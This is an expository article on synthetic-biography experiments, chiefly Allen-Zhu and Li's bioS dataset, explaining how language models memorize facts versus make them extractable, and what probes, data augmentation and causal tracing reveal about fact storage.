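# Synthetic-biography experiments on how language models store and extract facts

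## How a synthetic-biography experiment is built

A synthetic-biography experiment is a controlled test of how a language model stores and retrieves facts. Researchers write short biographies of invented people, train a small model on the biographies, and then ask it questions about those people. Unlike with a model trained on the web, they know how often each fact appeared in the training data, how it was worded, and whether the data included questions about it, because they created the data.

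The design comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, a series of papers on small models and artificial data. They posted the part on storing and extracting knowledge on 25 September 2023, and a companion paper in the series, on manipulating stored facts, dates from the same month. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) later measured how many facts a model can hold, and *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) followed the facts through training. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked, in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, whether a model that fails a question lacks the fact or has it but cannot retrieve it when asked that way. Researchers have also used the biographies to compare network architectures, in *Physics of Language Models* (2025), and to measure how training with four-bit numbers slows the learning of rare facts, in *What the Loss Curve Misses*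 (2026).

### Terms from machine learning

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common English word is usually one token, while an unusual surname may take several.

The most widely used network for this job is the transformer. As Jurafsky and Martin describe it, each token passes through a stack of layers. At every layer, a list of numbers called the hidden state represents the token and takes in information from the tokens to its left. With few exceptions, the models in these experiments cannot use information from tokens to the right. When such a model has to fill in the city after "She grew up in", it can use everything earlier in the biography but nothing later.

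Pretraining sets the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The model predicts each next token in running text, and after every batch the training procedure changes the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a more specific set of examples, in this case questions with their answers.

*LoRA* (2021) introduced a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters. It freezes a pretrained weight matrix W and learns only a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with W + BA. For a 768 by 768 matrix and a rank-8 correction, this means training 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. The original weights don't change, which is useful for studying what the model learned in pretraining.

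A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the hidden states of a frozen model, an idea that goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). If a probe can predict a person's employer from the hidden state at the end of that person's name, then that state encodes the employer in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

### The contamination problem

A chatbot asked where Abraham Lincoln was born will probably answer Hodgenville, Kentucky. It may be extracting the fact from a biography it was trained on, or it may be repeating an answer that appeared alongside the same question in its training data, which researchers call contamination. Jurafsky and Martin note that language models' training data contain many FAQ lists and tables of factual questions, so contamination is a serious possibility for anyone famous. The answer looks the same in both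 cases, but only a model that can extract facts from biographies will be useful for a fact that appears in a single document and has never been written as a question.

Allen-Zhu and Li explain that deleting such questions from the data and training again is not enough. A filter that removes "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?" can miss a question about the city where he grew up, a more complicated version in French, or an ungrammatical one like "Where Abraham Lincoln birth in?", and any of these could teach the model the answer.

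Later work on benchmark tests supports them. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) showed that models trained on reworded test questions matched GPT-4 on three widely used benchmarks. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much rewording gets past filters. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for items that matched programming test problems in content but not in wording, then ran published filters on the resulting pairs. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. Together, the filters removed 10.9% for one benchmark and 0.6% for the other.

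Those are programming problems, and the rates for one-line questions about people may well differ. But most of these filters compare strings, so they can also miss a reworded statement of Lincoln's birthplace. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes scanning all the training data for runs of eight tokens shared with 208 benchmarks. The developers acknowledge that the scan will not find paraphrased or translated items.

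Even with a perfect filter for questions, an experimenter would still have to vary how often a fact occurs, and in how many wordings, to learn what makes it retrievable. *The Future of Facts* (2026) uses invented facts because it is difficult to estimate how often a given real fact occurs at the scale of modern training data, even with full access to the data.

### Building bioS

Allen-Zhu and Li named their main dataset bioS. It describes 100,000 people, and a program generates all of it in a few steps.

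The program first draws a name from pools of 400 first names, 400 middle names and 1,000 last names, which allow 160 million combinations. If the full name has already been used, the program draws again, so no two people share one.

It then gives each invented person six attributes, each a single fact about that person. It draws the birth date, birth city, university, major and employer independently, with every value equally likely. The sixth attribute, the work city, is always the city of the employer's headquarters, so everyone who works for Meta works in Menlo Park, California.

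Finally, the program turns the attributes into text. For each attribute, it picks one of about 50 sentence templates at random and fills in the name and value. In the basic version, the six sentences always come in the same order. The full name appears once, at the start, and a randomly chosen pronoun (he, she or they) replaces it afterwards. The biographies average 73 tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer.

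| Attribute | Possible values | Templates | Accuracy of the best blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 (200 years × 12 months × 28 days) | 46 | 0.0015% |
| Birth city | 200 | 49 | 0.5% |
| University | 300 | 49 | 0.33% |
| Major | 100 | 52 | 1% |
| Employer | 263 | 47 | 0.38% |
| Work city | follows from the employer | 48 | 13.7% |

Here is a biography made to the same recipe:

> Marisol Dean Hartwick was born on March 14, 1962. She grew up in Durham, NC. She took her degree at Oklahoma State University. She majored in Physics. She had a job at Microsoft. She worked in Redmond, WA.

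Nobody checked the biographies for plausibility. Birth years run from 1900 to 2099, so the data includes a United Airlines employee born in 2088, and a person's major may have nothing to do with their job. This does no harm, and the independence of the attributes is a large part of the method's value. *How do language models learn facts?* lists it as the first advantage of such data, because when no fact follows from any other, an experimenter can separate recall from reasoning. In the original bioS, five of the six attributes are independent in this way, but work city depends on the employer. A model could get Hartwick's work city right by remembering that she worked for Microsoft and that Microsoft employees work in Redmond, without having linked Redmond to her name. Scores for work city therefore need to be interpreted separately.

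The whole dataset has about 7.3 million tokens, while Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, was trained on more than 15 trillion, according to Jurafsky and Martin. A bioS model is also trained only on six-sentence biographies written in stock phrases, which are very unlike web text. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore had a Llama model write freer biographies of the same invented people for a second dataset, called bioR.

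### Training, questions and scoring

Training starts from random parameters, so the model has no earlier knowledge. For bioS, Allen-Zhu and Li mostly used a GPT-2 network with 124 million parameters and an updated method of encoding token positions. They joined biographies in random order into sequences of 512 tokens and trained for 80,000 steps, with 96 sequences in each step. The total is about 3.9 billion tokens, or about 540 passes over the dataset. Each occurrence of a fact in training, in any wording, counts as one exposure, so every fact gets about 540 exposures. In the basic version, bioS single, each person has only one biography, so the wording is identical in every exposure.

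Everyone's biography goes into this stage. The next stage, QA fine-tuning, uses questions, six for each person. For Hartwick they are:

- What is the birth date of Marisol Dean Hartwick? (March 14, 1962)
- What is the birth city of Marisol Dean Hartwick? (Durham, NC)
- Which university did Marisol Dean Hartwick study? (Oklahoma State University)
- What major did Marisol Dean Hartwick study? (Physics)
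- Which company did Marisol Dean Hartwick work for? (Microsoft)
- Where did Marisol Dean Hartwick work? (Redmond, WA)

Allen-Zhu and Li divide the population into two halves of 50,000. They fine-tune the model on the questions and answers about one half and test it on the questions about the other half, the held-out people. The model has met the biographies of the held-out people hundreds of times and has never seen a question about any of them. (They also ran a variant, mixed training, in which the first half's questions are in the training data from the start, together with all the biographies.)

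This split replaces the filter. The fine-tuning set contains 300,000 questions in the same six wordings as the test, which gives the model ample opportunity to learn the form of the questions and answers. If it fails on the held-out people, unfamiliarity with the task is unlikely to be the reason. If its accuracy is well above the rate of guessing, the answers must come from the biographies, because the facts appear nowhere else.

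A generated answer counts as correct only if it matches the true answer exactly. Synonyms and partial matches, such as "Durham" without the state, are wrong. The right-hand column of the table above gives the accuracy a model could reach if it knew the possible values but nothing about individuals. This is 1% or less for most attributes. The exception is the work city, where a model that always answers "New York, NY" would be right 13.7% of the time, because that share of the companies have their headquarters there. The average over the six attributes is about 2.7%.

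Some of Allen-Zhu and Li's measurements score only the first token of an answer, which is much easier to guess than the full answer. Many of the 300 university names begin with the same token, so guessing gets the first token right 37% of the time, compared with about 0.33% for the full name. A first-token score of 40% for universities would therefore be only slightly better than guessing.

### Memorized and extractable

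Two different tests can show that a model "has" Hartwick's birth city, and the experiments depend on keeping them apart.

In the first test, the model gets the opening of her biography as it appeared in the training data, up to and including "She grew up in". If it continues with "Durham, NC", the attribute is memorized, meaning that the model reproduces it when given the training text that precedes it. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models until next-token accuracy on the attributes was well above 99%, so by this test the models had memorized nearly all of them.

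For the second, the model is fine-tuned on questions and answers about other people and then asked, "What is the birth city of Marisol Dean Hartwick?" If it answers "Durham, NC", the attribute is extractable.

The question contains only her name and the kind of fact wanted, while the opening of her biography also contains her date of birth and the phrases that the program happened to choose for her. With 100,000 people spread over 67,200 possible dates, an average date belongs to one or two people, so a model could learn to continue from "March 14, 1962" and the wording around it to "Durham" while hardly using the name. It would then recite her biography perfectly but be unable to answer a question that gave her name without those cues. Allen-Zhu and Li's first models, trained on one fixed biography per person, recited the biographies almost perfectly and failed most of the questions.

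Whether a fact is extractable depends on the type of fine-tuning and the wording of the question as well as on the fact. A fact can fail the extraction test and still be stored in the parameters in some form, as the memorization test shows.

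## Facts that are memorized but cannot be extracted

The central experiment in *Physics of Language Models* uses the basic version of bioS, with one fixed-order biography per person. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could recite the biographies but got most of the questions about the held-out people wrong. Rewriting the biographies improved the models' answers, while a larger model, longer training and different fine-tuning settings made little difference.

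### One fixed biography per person

Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model with 124 million parameters for about 540 passes over the data. To check whether the extraction failure would persist, they also trained a larger model, with 682 million parameters, for 1,350 passes. Both models memorized the biographies, with first-token accuracy on the attributes above 99%.

Poor fine-tuning settings could cause a failure by themselves, so Allen-Zhu and Li tested a wide range. For full fine-tuning, which changes every parameter, they combined three learning rates (how far the parameters move at each step) with two strengths of weight decay (a pull toward zero that discourages large parameters). They ran each combination for 50,000 steps and reported the best score on the held-out people. Choosing settings by test score favors the model, which would be a flaw in a paper reporting a success but makes this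 failure more convincing.

The experiments also used LoRA, with corrections of rank 2 to 32 on the query and value matrices, which control how information moves between tokens. Ranks ranged from 0 to 128 on the embedding matrix, which turns each token into the numbers that enter the first layer. High ranks on the embedding matrix helped most, probably because the model had to adjust to questions, which were a new kind of input.

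After full fine-tuning, the models answered almost every question about the people in the fine-tuning set. Accuracy on the held-out people was close to zero for both model sizes, and LoRA improved it only slightly.

In the abstract of the conference version of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li report "0% accuracy, regardless of subsequent instruction fine-tuning". With the better LoRA settings, however, the smaller model averaged 9.7% over the six attributes. The two numbers are compatible because two attributes account for most of that average. Birth date reached 33%, and work city reached 13.8%, which is what a model would score by answering "New York, NY" every time.

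The companion paper on manipulating stored facts, also part of *Physics of Language Models*, lists scores of 4.0% for major, 2.3% for university and 1.1% for employer. The 9.7% average implies about 4% for birth city. These scores are several times the rate of guessing, so the model had linked a few names to their facts. "0%" is still a tolerable summary of them, but not of the score for birth dates, which a blind guess would get right 0.0015% of the time.

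Birth date is easier to extract because it comes in the first sentence, where the name is the only earlier text that identifies the person. To predict the birth date of Marisol Dean Hartwick, the invented physics graduate from the previous section, the model has to make some use of her name. For the birth city, it can rely on the date instead. Each later attribute has still more identifying text before it, and none of this added text appears in the question.

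The model could not extract the other two thirds of birth dates. The phrase between the name and the date may explain some of these failures. One person's biography uses "was born on" and another's uses "celebrates their life journey every year on", and in this dataset each person keeps the same phrase through all 540 passes. A model could therefore learn to rely on the phrase as well as the name, but the question doesn't include the phrase.

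### Rewriting the biographies

If the model fails because it relies on the surrounding text, varying that text should help. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by generating new versions of the biographies, a procedure they call knowledge augmentation. They kept the model, the number of training steps and the fine-tuning procedure the same, so a person with five biographies gets no more exposures than a person with one. Each of the five appears about 108 times, while a single biography appears 540 times.

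| Biographies per person | Wording | Sentence order | Mean accuracy on held-out people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One version | Same for everyone | 9.7% |
| 1 | One version | Shuffled once for each person | 4.4% |
| 5 | Five versions | Same for everyone | 41% |
| 5 | One version | Shuffled five times for each person | 70% |
| 5 | Five versions | Shuffled in every version | 96.6% |

To vary only the wording, the program writes five biographies of each person, using new sentence templates for each but keeping the sentences in the usual order. "She grew up in Durham, NC" in one biography might become "She owes her roots to Durham, NC" in another. The model can no longer depend on any one phrase, and mean accuracy rises from 9.7% to 41%.

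It can still depend on the earlier facts, since the birth date precedes the birth city in all five versions. The scores for individual attributes in the companion paper fit this explanation. They are 30.9% for university, 43.5% for major, 10.2% for employer and still only 13.8% for work city, which is no better than always answering New York. Given the mean of 41%, birth date and birth city must average about 74%. The gains are therefore largest at the start of the biography, where few other facts come before the answer, and smallest at the end.

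When each person still has only one text but the sentence order differs from person to person, mean accuracy falls to 4.4%. This is the only change that lowered accuracy. University, major and employer barely change (2.4%, 5.0% and 3.5%). The loss is in birth date and birth city, the other two independent attributes, which can average only about 1% given that mean.

Part of the reason is that the birth date no longer always follows the name. This can't be the whole reason, because the date still follows the name for about one person in six. If the model could extract a third of those dates, as it did before, it would score about 5.5% on birth dates, but its actual score cannot be much above 2%. The model had apparently benefited from seeing everyone's facts in the same order. Varying the order across people removed that benefit, and each person's facts still appeared in only one fixed text.

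**Five shuffled copies of the same sentences.** This version changes only the order of each person's sentences, so the whole gain comes from order. Shuffling five times gives 70% extraction accuracy, much higher than rewording five times. Hartwick's birth city might follow her birth date in one copy, follow her employer in another, and come first in a third. Her name is the only identifying text certain to come before her birth city in every copy.

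Some attributes happened to come directly after the name, which explains part of the 70% that the model extracted, but probably not all of it. In five random orders, a given attribute has about a 60% chance of coming directly after the name at least once. Since the model extracted more than 60% of the attributes, it had probably also learned to extract some that never came directly after the name.

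Five biographies that vary in both wording and order bring mean accuracy to 96.6%. University is the lowest of the four attributes that the companion paper lists separately, at 91.3%.

Accuracy on work city changes most, rising from 13.8% with five wordings in a fixed order to 98.7% when the order varies. In the fixed order, "Microsoft" always comes before "Redmond, WA", so the model can predict the city from the company without linking it to the person. Allen-Zhu and Li demonstrated this in the companion paper by asking for both facts in one question. After pretraining on biographies in a fixed order, a model could name a person's company and then its location, but it did much worse when the question asked for the location first, because it could retrieve the city only through the company.

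A model that answers 96.6% of direct questions correctly may still struggle to use the facts in other tasks. Allen-Zhu and Li report in *Physics of Language Models* that models which reliably extract attributes still classify and compare them poorly unless they write the attributes out first.

Allen-Zhu and Li also replaced every pronoun with the person's full name, so that "She majored in Physics" became "Marisol Dean Hartwick majored in Physics". Each person still had one biography in the usual order. Extraction accuracy rose from 2.3% to 63.0% for university, from 4.0% to 55.7% for major and from 1.1% to 50.5% for employer. The model could still rely on all the earlier facts, so having the name close to the fact must help even when other cues remain. Accuracy for work city stayed at 14.1%. The employer still came just before the city and was a simpler way to predict it than the name.

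Allen-Zhu and Li write that even simple methods, such as shuffling sentences or translating them from English into French, can help make facts extractable. Translation replaces most of the words around a fact but leaves most names of people and companies unchanged. By their account, the variety need not come from dozens of carefully written English templates. They recommend that developers rewrite important but rare documents before pretraining. They argue that a small model can do this, since it has to paraphrase the facts but doesn't need to know them beforehand.

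### Rival explanations

The results so far suggest that the model ties each fact to the surrounding text instead of to the person's name. Allen-Zhu and Li's probes, described in the next section, support this. When each person has one fixed biography, the probes cannot read most attributes from the model's state at the name. But several more ordinary explanations could also account for a model that recites biographies well but answers questions about them badly.

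Model size does not explain the failure. The 682-million-parameter model failed too, even with almost 7,000 parameters for every person in the dataset. The smaller model's results are better evidence. It reached 96.6% on the same number of facts once the biographies varied, so it clearly had enough room. This is consistent with the later estimate in *Physics of Language Models* that a model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter.

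Too little training is also an implausible explanation. The larger model failed after 1,350 passes, and the smaller one succeeded with varied biographies in the same number of steps that had produced the failure. The full-name experiment counts against too much repetition as the main cause, because the model saw a single text per person hundreds of times and could still extract more than half of the universities, majors and employers. The comparison between one biography and five can't rule repetition out, because the model given five sees different texts and also sees each one only a fifth as often. Stopping after 108 passes over single biographies would help to separate the two effects.

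Fine-tuning on 300,000 questions might also overwrite what the model had learned about everyone else, a common problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Allen-Zhu and Li rule this out because LoRA leaves the pretrained parameters unchanged and does only slightly better. But with rank 8 on the query and value matrices and rank 128 on the embeddings, LoRA's corrections contain about 6.8 million numbers, equal to more than 5% of the model's parameters. Corrections of that size could interfere with recall even if the original parameters don't change. Stronger evidence against forgetting is that the same LoRA procedure gave 96.6% after pretraining on varied biographies. If the procedure generally destroyed access to stored facts, it should have done so there too.

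*Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) also checked for forgetting directly, by testing whether models could still complete the biographies after fine-tuning. It used three existing models with 2.8 to 4 billion parameters, already pretrained on ordinary text. The models were trained on one biography for each of 10,000 invented people, with its attributes in a fixed order, and then on questions about half of those people. Afterward, they still gave at least 88.7% of the attributes correctly when completing biographies, so they had retained most of the facts. They correctly answered at least 98.1% of the questions about people in the fine-tuning set, but on questions about the other half they scored more than 38 percentage points below versions of the same models trained on biographies and questions together.

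In mixed training, a model learns from biographies and questions together, and even one fixed biography per person then contains enough information for extraction. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model this way, with questions making up 80% of the training tokens, it answered 86.6% of the questions about the held-out people. Its accuracy rose in an unusual order, first on the questions it was training on, then on the biographies of the same people, later on the biographies of everyone else, and last on the held-out questions. Allen-Zhu and Li infer that the model stores facts from the questions first and then aligns the biographies with them, and they compare this to students who prepare for a test from past papers. A question contains a name and no other personal details, so the model has to link the answer to the name from the start. Raising the share of questions improved held-out accuracy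 further, especially when the biographies varied little. However, an 80% share is far from normal practice. Llama took only 2% of its training tokens from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.

To see why the order of training matters so much, Zhang and colleagues examined the hidden states of the Llama version of their models. For each fact, they compared the state when the model is about to complete the biography with the state when it is about to answer the question. If the two were similar, the model usually answered correctly. For a person's job, 76% of the held-out cases passed the similarity threshold after mixed training, against 20% when the questions came after the biographies. They argue that mixed training improves both kinds of prediction at once, which pushes the two states together. When the biographies come first, nothing in that stage of training prepares the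 model to reach the same state from a question.

Some of the link between similarity and success is built into the similarity measure. Zhang and colleagues compared the states only along certain directions, which they chose partly because differences along them were large for wrong answers and small for right ones. A second test is less open to this objection. They trained a classifier to read attributes from the states that questions produce, then applied it to the states from the biographies. In the models trained on the questions last, the classifier found many attributes in the biography states that it could not find in the question states, so these models had stored facts that the questions did not retrieve.

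### Can fine-tuning never recover the facts?

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that if pretraining has not linked a fact directly to the person's name, fine-tuning on questions may not fix this, "regardless of the prompts or finetune parameters". The evidence is strong for the settings they tried. They varied the learning rate, weight decay, LoRA ranks, model size and length of pretraining, and fine-tuned on questions about 50,000 people. But they only fine-tuned models to answer questions directly, and the models were pretrained only on biographies. Training a model to write out a person's biography before answering might work better. The success with questions that ask for the company before its location suggests this, at least if the model can begin the biography correctly from the name.

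In one case, fine-tuning does recover facts from a single rigid text. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) taught invented facts to models already pretrained on ordinary text. They wrote each fact as a name, a meaningless token that stood for the relation, and the answer. For the fact that Gene Finley's mother is Cody Ross, the training text was "Gene Finley", the token for "mother", then "Cody Ross".

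Wu and colleagues ran their main experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on 100 facts for each of five relations, such as a person's mother or a book's author, repeating each fact 20 times in this form. They then fine-tuned it for a single pass on 50 of the facts, with one natural wording, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" Accuracy on facts outside the fine-tuning set reached 76%, compared with 36% on natural wordings before fine-tuning. Their scoring is more lenient than Allen-Zhu and Li's, since an answer counts if the correct name appears anywhere in the 50 generated tokens. The gain is still large, and all eight models they tried, which ranged from 1 to 14 billion parameters, improved.

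In a smaller test with 100 facts about authors, after eight passes over a single fact in a single wording, the model answered every question in that wording and about three quarters of those in new wordings. More rote learning also led to better extraction. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned on 50 of the author facts, accuracy in the training wording was 38% after three passes of memorization and 100% after 20. This is further evidence that repetition alone does not make facts impossible to extract.

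These results are consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's data, but they contradict a general rule that fine-tuning cannot recover facts from a single fixed text. In Wu and colleagues' format, only the name identifies the person, so the model cannot predict the answer from a birth date or an employer. Almost the same is true of birth dates in bioS, the only attribute that fine-tuning recovered in any quantity from single biographies.

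The format may not explain the whole difference, because the two experiments also differ in other ways. Wu and colleagues' models already knew English and had to learn hundreds of facts instead of 600,000. Prior knowledge of English cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues' models had it too and still did badly on held-out people when the questions came after the biographies. But Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 people, many more than Wu and colleagues did, so the number of facts may also matter. Teaching a pretrained model the same few hundred facts in both formats would show how much of the difference is due to the text around each fact.

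## Where the model attaches a person's attributes

Models trained on one fixed text per person behave as if each fact were tied to the text around it. Allen-Zhu and Li checked this inside the network by training two kinds of linear probe on their pretrained models. A position probe reads attributes from the hidden state at chosen points in a biography. A name probe reads them when the model has received only the person's full name.

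The model's parameters store all the facts, and the network computes its hidden states afresh for every text. A fact is attached to a name if the name alone is enough to bring the fact into the hidden state, regardless of which parameters hold it.

### The position probe

The position probe uses six tokens in the biography of Marisol Dean Hartwick, the invented physics graduate. Each is the last token before an attribute, from "on" in "was born on" to "in" in "She worked in". At each token, a linear classifier takes the hidden state from the model's last layer, a list of 768 numbers, and predicts the attributes that the biography has not yet given.

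Training keeps the pretrained network frozen and adjusts only the classifier, a normalization step in front of it, and a rank-2 correction to the embedding matrix. The correction has about 102,000 parameters, less than 0.1% of the model's size, and helps the network adapt to an unfamiliar task. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a rank-4 correction worked no better. Adding corrections to the query and value matrices also did not help much for the models trained on one text per person.

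The probe is trained on the biographies of half the people and tested on the other half, so that it cannot score well by memorizing answers. The program drew the attributes at random, so the employers of the first 50,000 people give no information about the employers of the rest. If the probe does better than guessing on people it was not trained on, the facts must have come from the frozen network.

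These scores are for the model trained on one fixed biography per person. They count only the first token of each attribute, which is why guessing does so well on universities.

| Position of the probe | University | Major | Employer | Work city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the birth city | 37.1% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 15.4% |
| Just before the university | 99.2% | 5.4% | 1.3% | 14.9% |
| Just before the major | | 99.9% | 2.4% | 13.0% |
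| Just before the employer | | | 99.5% | 69.1% |
| Just before the work city | | | | 100% |
| Guessing | 37.0% | 4.0% | 1.5% | 14.8% |

The scores near 100% are expected because the model has memorized the biographies, so its last layer must be able to predict "Microsoft" just before that word appears. The earlier positions are more informative. Even after Hartwick's name, birth date, birth city and university, the probe identifies the employer only 2.4% of the time.

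Work city is the exception, because the probe can read it one sentence early 69.1% of the time. At that point the model is about to write the employer, and the employer determines the city. This fits the previous section's finding that the model reaches the work city through the employer.

When each person instead has five biographies with different wordings and sentence orders, the probe predicts each attribute with at least 99.8% accuracy from the first position. At that point, the model has received only the person's name and a short phrase such as "was born on".

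Changing only the wording or only the order gives results in between. With five wordings in a fixed order, the scores at the first position are 44.6% for birth city, 42.0% for major and 5.5% for employer. With one wording in five orders, they are 58.0% for birth city, 72.5% for major and 97.0% for employer.

The scores for shuffled biographies need a correction because the attribute being probed sometimes comes next in the text. For the model trained on one shuffled text per person, the probe finds the birth city 19.2% of the time at the first position and 53.3% at the fifth. If the city has not yet appeared, it comes next 16.7% of the time at the first position and 50% at the fifth, so nearly all of the score comes from texts in which the model is about to write the city. The same correction lowers the 58.0% score for five orders to about 50%, which is still far above guessing.

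A low score is also weaker evidence than a high one. The probe reads the last layer, whose state at a token serves only to predict the next token. In a transformer of this kind, later tokens take information from earlier layers, so a fact could be present in the middle of the network at Hartwick's name and have faded by the last layer. It could also be there in a form that a linear classifier can't read. The extraction failures make these possibilities less likely, because fine-tuning could change the later layers but still recovered few of the facts.

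### Other facts as a key

Suppose the model has reached "She took her degree at" in Hartwick's biography and has to predict "Oklahoma State University". Her full name identifies her, since nobody else has it. About 1.5 other people on average share her birth date, since there are 100,000 people and only 67,200 possible dates. But there are 13.4 million combinations of birth date and birth city, and fewer than 1% of people share both with anyone else, so "March 14, 1962" and "Durham, NC" together identify Hartwick almost as well as her name does.

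Predicting the birth city is harder because only the date comes before it. A model that used the date alone would get about half of the cities right. But in the basic dataset, each person's text keeps the same phrases throughout training. The date and the phrase that introduces it (one of 46) together uniquely identify about 97% of people.

Training rewards a correct prediction however the model reaches it, so it does not favor the person's name over other facts as the key to an attribute, even though a question gives only the name. Allen-Zhu and Li call using other facts as keys "flawed logic", although it works well on the training text.

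The arithmetic shows only that such keys exist. The best evidence that models use them comes from the biographies with five wordings in a fixed order, where no single phrase is reliable but the earlier facts still are. Although the name is present from the start of these biographies, the probe's accuracy on the major rises from 42.0% at the start to 60.1% after the birth date and 76.1% after the birth city.

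Allen-Zhu and Li looked at these dependencies more closely with a dataset called bioS couple. They grouped the six sentences into three pairs and put the pairs in random order, but always placed birth date before birth city, university before major, and employer before work city. In the main version, which has two biographies per person, the probe's accuracy on the second attribute of a pair depended heavily on whether the first had already appeared. Giving each person five biographies weakened this dependence but did not remove it.

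Part of that contrast follows from the design. The birth city comes directly after the birth date, so the position between them is immediately before the city, where any model that has memorized the text will score well. The lower scores before the date are better evidence. When all six sentences can appear in any order, two varied biographies per person are enough for the probe to read the birth city 99.9% of the time at the first position. Keeping the date in front of the city therefore seems to make it harder for the model to link the city to the name.

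Moving a sentence within the training text is a more direct test. In *Where is the answer?*, Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained Llama-2 models on biographies of 3,000 invented people with nine attributes each. Every biography used the same sentence templates, so the wording could not identify anyone. They then moved the birthday sentence to different places in the biographies and trained a new model for each version. The later the sentence came, the worse the models did on questions about birthdays, although the fact and its wording had not changed. The same happened with Wikipedia articles about films.

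Saito and colleagues also tried to make the earlier text less useful as a key. During training, they replaced random input tokens with wrong ones but kept the correct next token as the target. This made facts in the middle and at the end of a text much easier to extract. Shuffling sentences and randomly blocking attention to earlier tokens also helped. All three changes make any particular piece of earlier text less reliable for prediction, so the results support the explanation based on keys. They also suggest that the problem is not limited to small models trained from scratch.

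### The name probe

A drawback of the position probe is that even its first position comes after a phrase from the biography, so some of what the probe finds there may depend on that phrase. Allen-Zhu and Li noticed that the birth date could become easier to read after words like "was born on". With one fixed text per person, the probe reads the birth month perfectly at the first position, yet the model answers only a third of the questions about birth dates.

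The name probe gives the model only a person's full name, between a start token and an end token, and reads the last layer's state at the end token. The network again stays frozen, and training adjusts a linear classifier and a correction to the embedding matrix. The correction has rank 16 because a name on its own is less like the training text than a biography is. It contains about 816,000 parameters, or 0.7% of the model's size. Raising the rank to 64 gave no clear benefit.

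Across the differently augmented datasets, the name probe's accuracy at reading attributes from a person's name closely matched the share of questions that the model could answer after fine-tuning. The pattern was similar for bioR, the biographies written by a Llama model.

The position probe's early scores are also often close to the extraction scores. When the full name replaces every pronoun, the probe identifies the employer 53.1% of the time from the position just before the birth city, and the model answers 50.5% of the employer questions correctly. With five wordings in a fixed order, the corresponding figures for major are 42.0% and 43.5%. The employer figures in that dataset differ more, at 5.5% and 10.2%.

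Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that extraction is a simple operation. A linear probe on one hidden state recovers about as many facts as fine-tuning does, although fine-tuning can adjust attention in every layer. If the model had stored the missing facts in a more complicated form that fine-tuning could extract, fine-tuning should have scored well above the probe.

### A model that reads in both directions

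One possible explanation for the problem of keys is that the model reads only from left to right. BERT, an older type of transformer, learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, so nothing in its training should favor facts that come earlier. Allen-Zhu and Li built a BERT-like version of their GPT-2 model by letting every token attend to every other, and trained it on bioS for 150,000 steps, nearly twice as long as the original.

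During training, each word had a 15% chance of being selected for prediction. The program replaced most of the selected words with a mask token, swapped some for random words and left a few unchanged. For the test, the researchers followed each question with one mask token per answer token, and the model had to fill in all of them correctly.

The model did well on birth dates and majors but badly on the other attributes, even after training on varied biographies. It did badly on those because it could often guess a hidden word from the words next to it during training. When "Bellevue" is hidden in "Bellevue, WA", the state is still visible more than 85% of the time and narrows the choice to a few cities. When "WA" is hidden, "Bellevue" identifies the state. The model can therefore fill in much of what is hidden by linking the two words to each other instead of to the person. Training hides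 both words at once in only about 1.4% of cases, but in a question both are always missing.

A birth date also has several parts, but the day doesn't help predict the month or the year, so the model has to get each part from somewhere else. Many majors are single words, with no neighboring word that would help predict them. The name probe's results again matched the extraction results. Reading in both directions makes the order of the facts matter less, but it also lets the model use other words as a shortcut.

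Later work on a related problem also found limits to this kind of training. Models that read from left to right often learn a fact in one direction only. A model trained on "A is the mother of B" may be unable to say who B's mother is. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two forms of masked training on four tests of such reversals. Masked training could solve the problem, but only if it made the model predict the entity it would later have to name. Their probes suggested that the model had stored the two directions as separate entries, and they found little evidence of a single record that it could use in both directions.

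### Factual recall in models trained on web text

Invented biographies are unlike web text, so these results are worth comparing with studies of larger models that learned real facts. Those studies separately examine each transformer layer's attention part, which moves information between tokens, and its feed-forward part, which transforms each token's hidden state independently.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a method called causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its hidden states. They ran each prompt again with random noise added to the subject's name, which made the correct answer less likely. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one of the original hidden states and measured how much of the lost probability came back.

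Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the feed-forward parts accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for 1.6. So the model seems to look up facts about the Space Needle when it reaches the end of the name, mainly in the feed-forward parts of the middle layers.

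Meng and colleagues then changed facts by editing one feed-forward matrix W. They treated W as a table that maps a key vector k, representing the subject, to a value vector v, representing its properties. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, they chose a new v and adjusted W so that Wk = v, while changing the outputs for other keys as little as possible. They computed k by averaging over 50 random texts that ended in the subject's name, which made it largely independent of context. The edited model gave the new answer for 99.8% of 10,000 test facts. But ordinary fine-tuning reached 99.6%, so a successful edit is weak evidence about where the original fact was stored.

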